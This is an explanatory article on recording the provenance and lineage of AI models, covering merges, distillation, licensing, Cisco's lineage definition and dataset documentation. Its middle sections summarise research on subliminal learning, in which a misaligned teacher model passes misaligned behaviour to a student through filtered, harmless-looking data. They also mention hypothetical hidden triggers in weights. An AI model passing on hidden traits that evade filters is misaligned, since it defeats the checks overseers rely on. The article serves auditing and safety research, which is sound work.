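# Provenance and lineage tracking for AI models

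## What the provenance of an AI model is and why it is recorded

The provenance of an AI model is the history of the data, code, people and any earlier models that went into making it. Lineage is the part of that history that links a model to its parents and descendants. Provenance matters because developers often build models from other models, many of them made by strangers. Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing AI models, held 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, according to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026). Uploaders decide whether to name a model's parents, and nobody checks the information they give.

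### Making models from other models

Training an AI model adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Developers save the weights at intervals, and each saved state is called a checkpoint. A base model is a trained model that people use to make other models.

Developers can make a new model from existing ones in several ways. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on new data. A cheaper variant leaves the existing weights unchanged and trains a small extra set, called an adapter, that works properly only with the exact checkpoint it was made for. Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one, often by a weighted average, with no further training. Quantization stores the weights at lower numerical precision, which makes the model smaller and cheaper to run but sometimes less accurate. Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher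 model's outputs, without copying any of the teacher's weights.

People publish modified models on hubs such as Hugging Face, where others download them and modify them further. Families of models grow quickly this way. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) mapped 1.86 million models on the site. One example they give is IBM's language model Granite 3.1, which had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Eighteen of these were derived directly from IBM's model, and only two of the eighteen had descendants of their own.

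### The record as a graph

*PROV-DM* (2013), a standard from the web standards consortium W3C, is a widely used scheme for recording such histories. It has three kinds of node. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program that bears some responsibility for what happened. Arrows connect the nodes and mostly point back in time. For a fine-tuned model, the new checkpoint "was generated by" a training run, the run "used" an older checkpoint and a dataset, and the run "was associated with" the company that carried it out.

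In a hypothetical example, a base model B has two fine-tunes, F1 and F2, which somebody merges into M. A developer then fine-tunes M into S, using text generated by a teacher model T, which is itself a fine-tune of B. S is then quantized into Q, which a hospital deploys.

| Activity | Entities used | Entity generated |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | B, a dataset | F1 |
| Fine-tuning | B, a second dataset | F2 |
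| Merging | F1, F2 | M |
| Fine-tuning | B, a third dataset | T |
| Text generation | T | T's training texts |
| Fine-tuning | M, T's training texts | S |
| Quantization | S | Q |

A different organisation may be responsible for each row, and the record would list each organisation as an agent. The result is no longer a tree, because M has two parents. Three routes lead from B to Q, one each through F1, F2 and T. On the route through T, only text passes from T to S.

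Hubs record much less than this. Hugging Face's documentation page *Model Cards* describes a field where uploaders can list one or more base models, and four relations between a model and its base: adapter, merge, quantized and finetune. The maker of S would enter M as the base model. There is no obvious place to enter T, because none of the four relations describes a teacher, though the maker could list T's texts as a dataset.

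Under the W3C standard, using something in an activity does not make the product a derivative of it. An artist may mix a paint and never put it on the canvas, and a developer may load a second checkpoint during a training run only to compare scores, without affecting the new weights. W3C declines to specify when a derivation exists, so anyone recording AI models needs separate rules for what counts as a parent. The standard also treats a set of provenance statements as an entity, called a bundle, with its own author and date. A reader of Q's record will want to know whether the maker of S wrote the entry about T or somebody guessed at it two years later.

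### Six kinds of information

"Where does this model come from?" is really several questions. Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Models don’t have passports*, a study by the networking company Cisco and VAIL, a firm that compares models by their behaviour, separate six kinds of supply-chain information:

1. Organisational attribution: who developed, released, licensed or distributes the model.
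2. Weight provenance: the chain of checkpoints and changes that produced its weights.
3. Data provenance: where its training and test data came from, and what people did to them.
4. Influence through other models' outputs: which models wrote its training text, labelled it, or scored its answers during training.
5. Operational control: who hosts the running system, and who can update it or switch it off.
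6. Behaviour: how the model responds, including any resemblance to other models.

(They keep the bare term "model provenance" for the weights alone, which is narrower than the usual sense.)

The name of a model's publisher is not always enough to establish the rest of its provenance. In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that makes an AI coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2. Cursor's announcement did not mention that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. VentureBeat reported that a developer found this out within hours by routing Cursor's traffic through his own server and reading the model's identifier. Cursor then confirmed it. eWEEK's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) quotes a Cursor vice president as saying that the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total computing.

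Knowing a model's parent does not tell you what data was used to train it further. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor continued Kimi's training on a large data mix consisting mostly of code, and information about Kimi would not show what was in that mix. Knowing the data also does not tell you which weights a model descends from, since two teams could train from scratch on the same dataset and get models with no common ancestor.

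The Nemotron models from the chip maker NVIDIA show why a provenance record needs a separate entry for models whose outputs were used in training. Some Nemotrons start from the weights of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, while others start from NVIDIA's own weights or Meta's Llama. NVIDIA also documents using Qwen models to write synthetic training data. Knowing that Qwen wrote some of a Nemotron's training text is therefore not enough to identify whose weights it started from, and a Nemotron that started from Llama's weights may still have been influenced by Qwen.

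Behaviour is weaker evidence of a model's origin than it looks. Chang and colleagues found that the Nemotrons built on NVIDIA's own weights behaved more like Qwen than the mix of models in the catalogue would predict, but their weights were not more similar to Qwen's than expected. Training on text from Qwen might explain this, but the study could not rule out chance or differences between its two catalogues and methods.

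Finally, control of a model can be independent of the other facts. If a firm downloads Qwen and runs it on its own isolated servers, Alibaba receives no prompts and cannot update the model or turn it off. A rule against foreign models would block this deployment unnecessarily if its aim were to stop data leaking abroad, but it would have a better case if its aim were to avoid hidden flaws in the weights, since where a model runs doesn't change its weights. Which of the six facts someone needs depends on what they are worried about.

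### What people use the record for

The most obvious use of provenance records is to trace a defect. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group, reported that LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned images, contained 1,008 items of child sexual abuse material. Developers had trained Stable Diffusion and other image generators on LAION-5B, and the researchers recommended ending distribution of such models where feasible. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) recounts that nobody could list these models, because no software connected the dataset to them. Tracing also works backwards, from a faulty model to its sources. If the hospital finds that Q gives wrong doses for children, the fault may lie in B, F1, F2, the merge, T's texts or the quantization, so an investigator has to follow every branch.

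Provenance also matters for licensing, because the terms attached to a parent model can bind its descendants. Google's licence for its Gemma models requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement. Laufer and colleagues found that when a descendant of a Gemma-licensed model carries a different licence, it is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, two permissive licences with no such condition. Across 320,065 parent-child pairs, about 15% had different licences, and the changes were mostly from restrictive towards permissive terms.

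*AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that traces licence terms through the lineage graph. It can show, for example, that a model inherits restrictions from Meta's Llama 3 8B several steps up. The tool flagged 55.46% of the 908,449 models it was run on. This figure includes models with missing or contradictory licence information, and the paper describes the rules as indications of risk, not legal judgements, so it is not a rate of infringement. It does suggest that downstream users often cannot rely on the licence label on a model's page.

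A third use is judging whether a safety claim still applies. A test result concerns the weights that were tested. Suppose F1's maker showed that F1 refuses to help with self-harm. Q differs from F1 by a merge, a round of fine-tuning and a quantization, any of which might have weakened the refusals. Cesarano and Monperrus note that even quantization alone can change a model's results on tasks that need precise arithmetic. People often keep using the original model's name for the quantized copy. The record shows the hospital which model was tested and what has happened to it since, but the hospital needs new tests to find out whether Q still refuses.

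The record also helps to assign responsibility. If Q harms a patient, the hospital, the quantizer, the maker of S and the maker of B may each blame another, and the agents in the graph show who did what. A list of inputs is not enough for this purpose. Cesarano and Monperrus would also include decisions, such as the safety thresholds and test scores that determined which candidate checkpoint was released. A person chooses each threshold, and changing it can change which model ships without altering any training input.

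The law gives limited help here. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) points out that licences set out liability as a model moves downstream, but that "derivative" is a far broader and vaguer term for models than for source code. It might include fine-tunes, a model's outputs, and even other models distilled from those outputs. T's licence could bind the hospital if the term is read broadly, whereas T's maker has no connection to Q if it is read narrowly.

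### Why nobody can rebuild the history later

With ordinary software, a lost build record is often recoverable, because an outsider who has the source code and the same tools can compile the program again and check that the result matches the original bit for bit.

Training doesn't repeat like that, partly because of rounding. In standard double-precision arithmetic, a computer that adds 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracts 10¹⁶ gets 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts first, it gets 1. The order of operations therefore matters, and on graphics processors it can vary from one run to the next. The tiny differences compound over millions of training steps, so two runs of the same procedure on the same machines end with different weights. Someone who guessed the recipe for S exactly could run it again and still have no match to prove the guess. A hash, which is a short value computed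 from a file that changes if any bit of the file changes, can confirm that two people hold the same copy of S, but it carries no information about how S was made.

Much of a model's history is never stored in its weights file. *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* (Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore, 2025) describes how researchers prepare datasets through many improvised transformations and set up their machines with commands they type as needed and then forget. The paper presents a software library that logs inputs, settings and outputs in the W3C format while the training script runs. It acknowledges that few people keep such records, because logging slows the work down and takes effort to set up, while any benefit comes later. Companies may also prefer not to disclose their training data, for commercial or legal reasons.

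Published documentation also gets shorter with each generation. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's model card, the document published alongside a model, is on average about twice as long as its child's. More than 60% of the models on Hugging Face document no parent. Some of these were trained from scratch and have no parent, so the share with an undocumented parent is smaller, though nobody knows by how much.

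Researchers can recover some of the lineage afterwards by comparing weights. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) tries to work out which model descends from which, though it was tested only on five small trees of seven to nine models, built for the purpose and containing no merges. Bin Adil and Aamir can estimate the proportions in which a merge comb­ines its parent models. Methods like these might find B behind Q, and perhaps F1 and F2 too if copies of both were still available. They would not find T, because distillation through text copies no weights. If the developer of S did not record where the training text came from, the hospital has no dependable way to learn that T was involved.

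## What makes one model the parent of another

Whether T belongs in Q's family tree depends on what counts as a parent, and people who trace AI models disagree about this. In 2026 Cisco published a definition, the Model Provenance Constitution, alongside a free tool for comparing models' weights. Cisco complained that one reviewer could call two models related, another could call them independent, and both could defend their answers. A company can't enforce a licence or trace a vulnerability without a consistent answer.

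### Cisco's definition

The Constitution treats two models as linked only when one model's weights led to the other's, either directly or through models in between. A pair has to meet at least one of five conditions:

| Condition | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct descent | Training that starts from a trained checkpoint | F1, fine-tuned from B |
| Indirect descent | Distillation from a teacher | A small model trained to match T's output probabilities |
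| Mechanical transformation | Quantization, merging, format conversion, or pruning (removing some of the weights) | Q, quantized from S |
| Identity | A byte-for-byte copy | B, uploaded again under another name |
| Transitivity | Any sequence of the above | Q and B |

Cisco also lists nine mechanisms that produce these links: copying or reformatting a file, fine-tuning, continued pretraining (more training on a broad mix of data), changing the vocabulary, distillation, changing the structure while keeping some weights, quantization and other compression, adding an adapter, and merging. The vocabulary is the set of tokens, or pieces of text, that a model reads and writes. If a developer gives B a new vocabulary suited to medical notes and retrains it, the result still descends from B.

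Eight kinds of resemblance do not count:

- Independent reproduction. Open LLaMA has the same architecture and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) as Meta's Llama 2, but its makers trained it from scratch.
- Different sizes within a family, such as Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B.
- Separate training on different data within a family, as with T5 and mT5.
- Separate training runs with the same random seed.
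- Similar architectures that different teams arrived at independently.
- Matching dimensions that came about by coincidence.
- A shared vocabulary without shared weights.
- A shared training objective.

Most of these exclusions are easy to accept, but excluding a shared random seed is less obvious. A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator, which usually sets a model's weights before training begins. Two runs with the same architecture and seed can therefore start from identical weights. Cisco doesn't count this as direct descent, which has to start from a trained checkpoint. That seems right for licensing, since nobody has put any work into random weights, but it is more doubtful for hidden traits, which pass more easily between some models that started from the same weights.

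The Constitution defines a link, which is broader than parenthood. Links are transitive, so B is linked to Q even though four steps separate them. A parent would be a model one step away, which requires a definition of a step. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a graph in which each node is a model at one point in its training. If F1's maker saved a checkpoint halfway through fine-tuning, strictly speaking that checkpoint is F1's parent and B is F1's grandparent. For most purposes it is probably enough to count only checkpoints that somebody published or used to make another model, as long as everyone who contributes to the record does the same.

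Other definitions based on weights are narrower than Cisco's. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counted a model as derived if its maker further trained, quantized or merged another model's weights. Its instructions to annotators don't mention distillation, so a model distilled from another could be its descendant under Cisco's definition but have no parent under this one.

### The argument for counting only weights

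Cisco's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People use provenance labels to enforce licences, trace vulnerabilities and audit suppliers, so different reviewers should give the same pair the same label.
2. Two models can share an architecture, training data, a tokenizer or benchmark scores without either being made from the other.
3. Counting such similarities would create false links. Licence terms would reach every model in an architecture family, and auditors would have to deal with a flood of false alarms.
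4. Weight derivation is a fact about how a model came to be, and reviewers can check it even if somebody has rewritten the metadata.
5. A false link does more harm than a missed one, so unclear cases should count as independent.

The point about false links is convincing. A hidden flaw in Llama's weights is no reason to recall a model that copied only Llama's design. (A bug in Llama's tokenizer would be a reason, so a record should list the tokenizer as a component even though it isn't a parent.) But this is only an argument against counting resemblance. T generated text, and training on that text changed S's weights. The existence of convergent designs is no reason to leave that influence out of a record.

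Cisco's definition also includes links that reviewers often can't check in the weights. It counts distillation as derivation, but Bin Adil and Aamir say that comparing weights inherently cannot detect it. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) reports that Cisco's tool misclassified four of 111 test pairs, and that the difficult cases included a 12-layer model distilled to 4 layers. For such pairs, reviewers depend on the developer's records.

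Whether a false link is worse than a missed one depends on how the answer will be used. Cisco reasons that a false link leads directly to a licensing accusation, an intellectual property claim or an incident notice, while manual reviews, licence audits and forensic analysis can still catch a missed link later. Let p be the probability that two models are linked, F the harm from a false link and N the harm from a missed one. Calling the models linked does less expected harm when pN > (1 − p)F, or equivalently when p > F/(F + N). If a false link is nine times as harmful as a missed one, the threshold is 90%.

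Now suppose somebody finds a hidden trigger in F2, and the hospital wonders whether Q descends from it. Testing Q unnecessarily would do little harm. If missing the trigger would be 19 times as harmful as an unnecessary test, the threshold falls to 5%, so no single default suits both cases. The hospital may also have nobody who can do a forensic analysis, and an "independent" label gives it a reason not to look for someone who can.

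A record can avoid some of this by distinguishing a lack of evidence for a link from evidence against one. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool makes a similar distinction, with separate verdicts for no match, insufficient evidence and a family resemblance it can't resolve.

Cisco accepts a link if the organisation that released the model names the parent and the method in its documentation, if somebody verifies the checkpoint by matching hashes, comparing layers or rerunning the script that made it, or if a third party has published a peer-reviewed or widely cited analysis. Similar names and architectures are not enough. This standard is strict enough that Composer 2 would presumably have counted as independent until Cursor confirmed its origin, because the developer who spotted Kimi's identifier in Cursor's traffic had little more than a name.

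### Why a merged model has no single base

A common recipe for merging F1 and F2 into M is task arithmetic. If each letter stands for all of a model's weights, the recipe might be:

M = B + 0.6(F1 − B) + 0.4(F2 − B)

F1 − B is the change that fine-tuning made to B to produce F1. The recipe starts from B and adds 60% of that change and 40% of the change that produced F2. Suppose a weight is 1.00 in B, 1.10 in F1 and 0.95 in F2. Its value in M is 1.00 + 0.6(0.10) + 0.4(−0.05), or 1.04.

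Multiplying out the brackets gives:

M = (1 − 0.6 − 0.4)B + 0.6F1 + 0.4F2 = 0.6F1 + 0.4F2

B's coefficient is zero, so anyone could make the same M, up to rounding, without B's file. F1 and F2 are therefore M's two parents, and B is its only grandparent. B still affects M because F1 and F2 each consist of B plus a change. Wherever neither round of fine-tuning altered a weight, M has the same weight as B.

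The coefficients don't have to add up to one. If they are 0.5 and 0.3, the formula becomes M = 0.2B + 0.5F1 + 0.3F2, and B is both a parent and a grandparent. Two popular methods, TIES and DARE, discard some of the changes before combining them. Where they discard both changes to a weight, M takes that weight directly from B, whatever the coefficients add up to.

"The base model is B" is therefore a true but incomplete account of M's origin. Suppose F2's maker trained it on stolen patient records. Someone searching for F2's descendants would not find M if M's page named only B. Naming F1 and F2 is better, but readers can then trace M back to B only if the pages for F1 and F2 name B.

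The proportions can mislead too. A coefficient of 0.4 does not mean that F2 accounts for 40% of M's behaviour. If fine-tuning changed F2 ten times as much as it changed F1, then 0.4(F2 − B) is a much bigger change than 0.6(F1 − B). Some merges also use different proportions in different layers, which a single pair of numbers can't describe, so it is safer to keep the whole recipe.

### How common several parents are

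Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 fine-tuning links among the 1.86 million models they mapped, and found that merges were considerably rarer than other ways of making one model from another. Quantizations can be numerous, but they rarely have descendants. Thirteen of Granite 3.1's eighteen direct descendants were quantizations, but the only two with descendants of their own were fine-tunes. Some families on the site are nearly 40 generations deep.

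Horwitz and colleagues drew a smaller map of about 63,000 models with more than 65,000 links, in 28 separate groups. If every model had at most one parent, there would be slightly fewer links than models, so at least roughly 2,000 of the links, about 3%, must connect a model to an additional parent.

How developers derive one model from another varies a lot by field. Merging was about 35 times more common among language models than among vision models. Quantizations made up a large proportion of language models but less than 0.15% of vision models. Adapters were rare among audio models and image classifiers but increasingly common among image generators. About half of the models derived from Stable Diffusion 1.4 were adapters, as were the great majority of those derived from newer image generators such as Flux.

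Merged models may have more influence than you would expect from how many there are. Horwitz and colleagues measured a language model's influence by the downloads of its descendants, and merged models scored 30% higher on average than unmerged models with the same parent. This doesn't show that merging caused the difference, since people may choose to merge models that are already good.

Researchers often simplify the lineage of merged models. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) analyses 141,669 parent-child pairs from Hugging Face but keeps only one parent for each merged model, so that a merge with five parents doesn't count five times. This is reasonable for comparing how often people use each method, but it would be a bad way to trace a defect because it omits the other parents.

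Missing information is a bigger problem than simplification. Horwitz and colleagues found that fewer than 30% of models on Hugging Face name a parent, which leaves more than 70% that don't. (Bin Adil and Aamir cite this work for a figure of over 60%, but there it refers to models with no documentation at all.)

Some parents missing from the structured field are named in the model card's text. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested this on 2,055 derived models, nearly all fine-tunes, after the benchmark's makers had removed the field. A simple program that took the first model name in the text found the right base about 54% of the time. All of these models had a known parent, so the rate is likely to be lower for the majority of models, which have no documented parent.

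Long chains make the gaps worse. In *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), 36.0% of people who release models and 24.2% of those who use them raised the problem that intermediate steps become unclear after several rounds of fine-tuning, merging or compression.

### Whether a teacher is a parent

S's developer trained S on text that T generated. Cisco counts distillation as derivation, but its lists of mechanisms and exclusions don't mention training on another model's text. Cisco says synthetic data pipelines blur the line between knowledge transfer and original training, and it treats them as an open question. Since unclear cases count as independent, T does not currently count as an ancestor of S.

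Distillation is hard to separate from training on a model's text. In formal distillation, the student is usually trained on the teacher's probabilities for the next token. If teacher T gives "ten" a probability of 70%, "five" 20% and "two" 10%, the student learns to match all three. A student trained on T's text gets only the word T produced. But over thousands of similar sentences, T will produce "ten" about 70% of the time, so the student can gradually learn the same probabilities from the text. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) treats both methods as distillation, calling the first soft-label and the second hard-label.

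*Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) gives a much broader definition. A direct dependency is anything upstream that affects a model's training or weights. This includes the models that wrote its training text, the models that filtered that text, and the data used to train those filters. An indirect dependency influences the developers' decisions without entering training, as when a model judges test answers and the developers use the scores to decide what to do next. Comparisons and general citations don't count.

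| What happened | Cisco | Adhikesaven and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Merging F1 and F2 into M | Link | Direct dependency |
| Training a student to match T's probabilities | Link | Direct dependency |
| Training S on T's text | No link by default | Direct dependency |
| Using a model to filter S's training data | No link by default | Direct dependency |
| Using a model to judge which checkpoint to release | No link | Indirect dependency |
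| Copying only B's architecture | No link | Not a dependency on B's weights |

Using an AI agent that reads public documentation, Adhikesaven and colleagues found 1,060 dependencies behind four model releases, including some chains eight steps long. They traced part of the training data for DR Tulu, a research model, through another system to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. They also found several dependencies that a model's developers hadn't known about. The method finds only disclosed dependencies, so a model from a developer who discloses little can appear to have almost no ancestors.

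### Subliminal learning

The best evidence that a teacher model's identity matters comes from experiments in which the teacher's text looks harmless. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (*Nature*, 2026), Cloud, Le and colleagues showed that a student model can acquire a teacher's traits from text unrelated to those traits, an effect they call subliminal learning.

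In the main experiment, researchers gave a "teacher" model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, standing instructions to love owls and then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They collected 30,000 answers, threw out any that weren't plain numbers in the right format, and kept 10,000. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano, the "student", on those numbers, without the owl instructions. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before fine-tuning and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Students also named their teacher's favourite more often for all nine of the other animals and trees tested. Numbers from a teacher with no special instructions had no such effect.

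More worrying traits passed on as well. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects too, and had this teacher write lists of numbers. The researchers removed any list containing one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained a new copy of GPT-4.1 on the rest. Nearly 10% of the student's answers to neutral questions were misaligned, such as endorsing crime or violence. The rate was 0% for GPT-4.1 itself and below 1% for students of well-behaved teachers. When the student was trained on the teacher's written reasoning about school maths problems instead, the rate was about 8%, even though the researchers had discarded wrong answers and any reasoning that another model rated as suspicious.

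Cloud and colleagues tried in several ways to rule out the possibility that the filters had missed some hint of the trait. A model asked to identify the trait from the data did no better than chance. Putting the numbers in a model's prompt, instead of training on them, didn't shift its preferences. The trait also mostly failed to pass between different models, which would be odd if the numbers had a meaning any model could pick up. Among four OpenAI models, only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed preferences to each other, and an OpenAI developer has reportedly said these two started from the same weights. GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5-7B did not reliably affect each other.

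*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the *Nature* paper, stated that the teacher and student must share a base model. The *Nature* paper adds that a "behaviourally matched" base, meaning one that gives similar outputs, also works. This is based partly on an experiment with small networks that recognise handwritten digits. The researchers gave the networks extra outputs unrelated to digits, then trained a student to copy only those outputs on images of random noise. A student with the same starting weights as its teacher still learned to recognise digits. A student with different starting weights gained some of this ability only if the researchers had first trained it to imitate the teacher's starting state.

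The paper also proves a theorem for a simplified case in which a teacher and a student start with identical weights. The teacher takes one very small training step towards any goal, and the student then takes one step towards imitating the teacher's outputs on any inputs. The student's step never points away from the teacher's, and unless the two steps are exactly perpendicular, the student also gets better at the teacher's goal.

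If the student starts from the same weights as the teacher and trains with squared error, a common measure of error, it can't move in the opposite direction to the teacher's step. Let d be the direction of the teacher's step, ε its size, and J(x) the table of how much each output for input x changes when each weight changes. The teacher's step changes its outputs by about εJ(x)d. To reduce that gap, the student moves in proportion to the average of J(x)ᵀJ(x)d. The dot product of this average with d shows how far the two steps agree. It equals the average of |J(x)d|², which can't be negative. If the two models start from different weights, most of the gap between their outputs is unrelated to d, and the argument fails.

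The theorem doesn't guarantee the experimental results, because real training takes many steps on filtered samples of text. The traits in the experiments were also fairly simple, and some animal preferences didn't pass between copies of Qwen at all. Cloud and colleagues conclude that safety evaluations may need to examine where models and training data came from as well as how models behave.

Model T is a fine-tune of model B, and model S started from model M, whose weights also go back to B. T and S resemble GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. If T has a bad trait, S might pick it up by training on T's text, even if the text is filtered.

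### Transfer between unrelated models

Later work suggests that a shared base makes transfer much stronger but isn't necessary. Tang and colleagues repeated the number experiment with Pythia and OLMo, two families of small research models. They counted how many students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every student in a control group did.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
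|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

All of these rates were well above chance. Cisco counts separately trained models as independent even if they started from the same random weights, but the second row shows that preferences passed between such Pythia models more often and more strongly than between other separately trained Pythia models. OLMo didn't show the same difference, so this may not hold generally. Many of the largest effects between different Pythia models also came after training long enough to damage the student model's language ability, which a commercial developer would avoid.

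Tang and colleagues got more consistent results when the student wrote the text and the teacher supplied probabilities for each next token. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Cisco already counts this kind of training as derivation, so the result supports including distillation but is weaker evidence about T's text.

Other groups found no transfer between families. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo on Qwen's numbers and Qwen on OLMo's, and neither student reliably picked up a preference for cats, dogs or tigers. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen model trained to count letters passed some of the skill to another copy of Qwen through its answers to general instructions. The best Qwen student reached 59.8% accuracy, 32.5 points above the original model. A student from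 NVIDIA's Nemotron family scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control.

Preferences seem to pass between model families more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes how Google's Gemma 3 12B wrote answers with a hidden fondness for subjects such as Catholicism, New York City or Stalin. The researchers removed anything that mentioned the subject even implicitly, but Qwen and OLMo students still acquired the fondness. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) suggest that the text probably kept faint traces of meaning, since people and AI judges can often identify the subject by reading it. If so, the filtering failed, and the mechanism differs from the one in the theorem. This makes little difference to a lineage record, because the teacher's preference reached an unrelated student either way.

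A model can pass on a trait without generating any training data. In logit-linear selection, a teacher scores existing pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and the developer trains a student on the pairs that best fit a hidden instruction. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that these effects carry over to different student models.

### What a record should hold under either definition

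Supporters of Cisco's definition can reply that if every model that wrote, filtered or scored training data were a parent, most new language models would have hundreds of parents, and the word would no longer be useful for enforcing a licence. They can add that subliminal learning is strongest between models with the same base, and a record of weights already shows that S and T both descend from B. The influence of text could be listed separately from weight provenance, as it is in the study by Cisco and VAIL.

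Supporters of the broader definition can answer that Cisco stopped relying on weights alone when it included distillation. Knowing that S and T share the base B also isn't enough to tell that S trained on T's text, since B may have thousands of other fine-tunes that had no effect on S. If a developer leaves out a teacher because it isn't technically a parent, nobody can later recover its name from S's weights.

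The second, broader answer is the better guide to record-keeping, though Cisco's narrower sense of "parent" is still useful for licensing. A record doesn't need a single definition of "parent" if it labels every link by type. A lawyer can then follow only the links that pass on weights, and a safety researcher can follow all of them.

For the merged model M, the record would include the hashes of F1, F2 and B, the merge method, and the coefficients, listed for each layer if they vary. For the student model S, it would include the exact version of the teacher T and T's own parents, since the risk depends partly on whether teacher and student share a base. It would also show whether T supplied text, probabilities, scores or a selection of existing data, how much of the training data this affected, and which filters the developer applied.

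A lineage record should include the training method as well as the teacher's name, because two students trained on the same data from the same teacher can behave very differently. Feng and colleagues trained students on the same 25,800 lists of numbers, generated by a teacher model with a preference for cats. A student whose weights could all change during training named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, while one trained with the smallest possible adapter did so 87% of the time.

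Each link also needs a source and a status: documented by the developer, verified from the files, inferred by somebody else, or unknown. The status will often be unknown, because a developer who trains on pages collected from the web usually can't tell which models wrote some of them. In that case, the record can contain at most the name of the collection and the date it was gathered.

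## Recording what a model was trained on

Suppose T's maker fine-tuned it on a file of 20,000 dosage questions that doctors had answered. Anyone relying on T needs to know what the file contains (each patient's age, weight and dose), where it came from (a hospital network that licensed it in 2025) and how people processed it. Developers often conflate these facts, but a good answer about one can hide a problem with another. Suppose many of the children in the file had no recorded weight, and T's maker filled each gap with the most common weight in the file, 70 kg. The source would still be reputable and 70 kg would look like an ordinary weight, so readers would need a note about the processing to know that T had learned adult doses for children.

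*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends writing down decisions like this one, including why the maker filled gaps instead of deleting the rows, so that the next user doesn't have to work them out from the lineage graph. These notes usually go in a datasheet.

### Datasheets

In electronics, every component comes with a document that lists its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, proposed the same for data. They put their questions into seven groups:

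- Motivation: who made the dataset, for what purpose, and who paid.
- Composition: what each item is, how many there are, what is missing, which groups of people appear, and whether the dataset depends on outside resources such as web pages.
- Collection process: how and when the makers got the data, what they paid the collectors, and whether the people described in it consented.
- Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling: what the makers changed, and whether they kept the raw data.
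- Uses: which tasks the data suits and which it doesn't.
- Distribution: who can get the data, and on what terms.
- Maintenance: who looks after the dataset and corrects it.

The datasheet's questions are worded to discourage yes-or-no answers. Gebru and colleagues also want dataset makers to answer them by hand, ideally after reading them before collecting any data, because the exercise is meant to make makers reconsider their plans. The result is the maker's own account in prose, and Gebru and colleagues say outright that a datasheet is not a tool for tracking provenance and does not prove what a dataset contains.

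Dataset documentation tends to be least complete about the details that matter most for tracking lineage. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that dataset pages on public repositories were most complete about uses, followed by motivation, and least complete about collection and processing, on which many had no information at all.

### Croissant and the Data & Trust Alliance standards

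Software has trouble reading prose, so Akhtar, Benjelloun and colleagues (2024) designed *Croissant*, a format for a machine-readable file that accompanies a dataset. The file has four layers: a general description, a list of the data files, the organisation of the records, and the meaning of the fields (for instance, which column is the label). An extension called Croissant-RAI adds many of the questions from datasheets.

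MLCommons, the consortium that maintains the Croissant format, added provenance in version 1.1. Its *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) says dataset makers should use the W3C's provenance vocabulary to link a dataset to whatever they derived it from. They can do this for the whole dataset, a file, a column or a single value. One example links ImageNet-C, a set of deliberately damaged pictures, to the original ImageNet through an activity labelled "Corruption Transformation". A program can follow these links from dataset to dataset, much as it would follow a chain of fine-tunes.

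MLCommons also strongly recommends a hash for every file in a versioned dataset, so developers can check that they downloaded the files the record describes. It advises against hashing a file that is still changing, such as this year's share prices.

A Croissant file must name a licence, but recording provenance is only recommended. Akhtar and colleagues counted over 400,000 datasets with Croissant files in 2024, and MLCommons (2026) gives 700,000. The Open Data Institute, which co-wrote version 1.1, puts the number above 800,000 on Hugging Face alone. Although these totals are good evidence that hubs support the format, hubs can generate the files from information they already hold, so a file's existence is weak evidence that anyone has recorded where the data came from.

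The Data & Trust Alliance, a consortium of large companies, published data provenance standards in 2024. The standards group their fields under source, provenance and use. They are meant for companies deciding whether they may use someone else's data, so they cover details such as the country where the data originated, the location of the consent documents, and the countries where the buyer may store or process the data.

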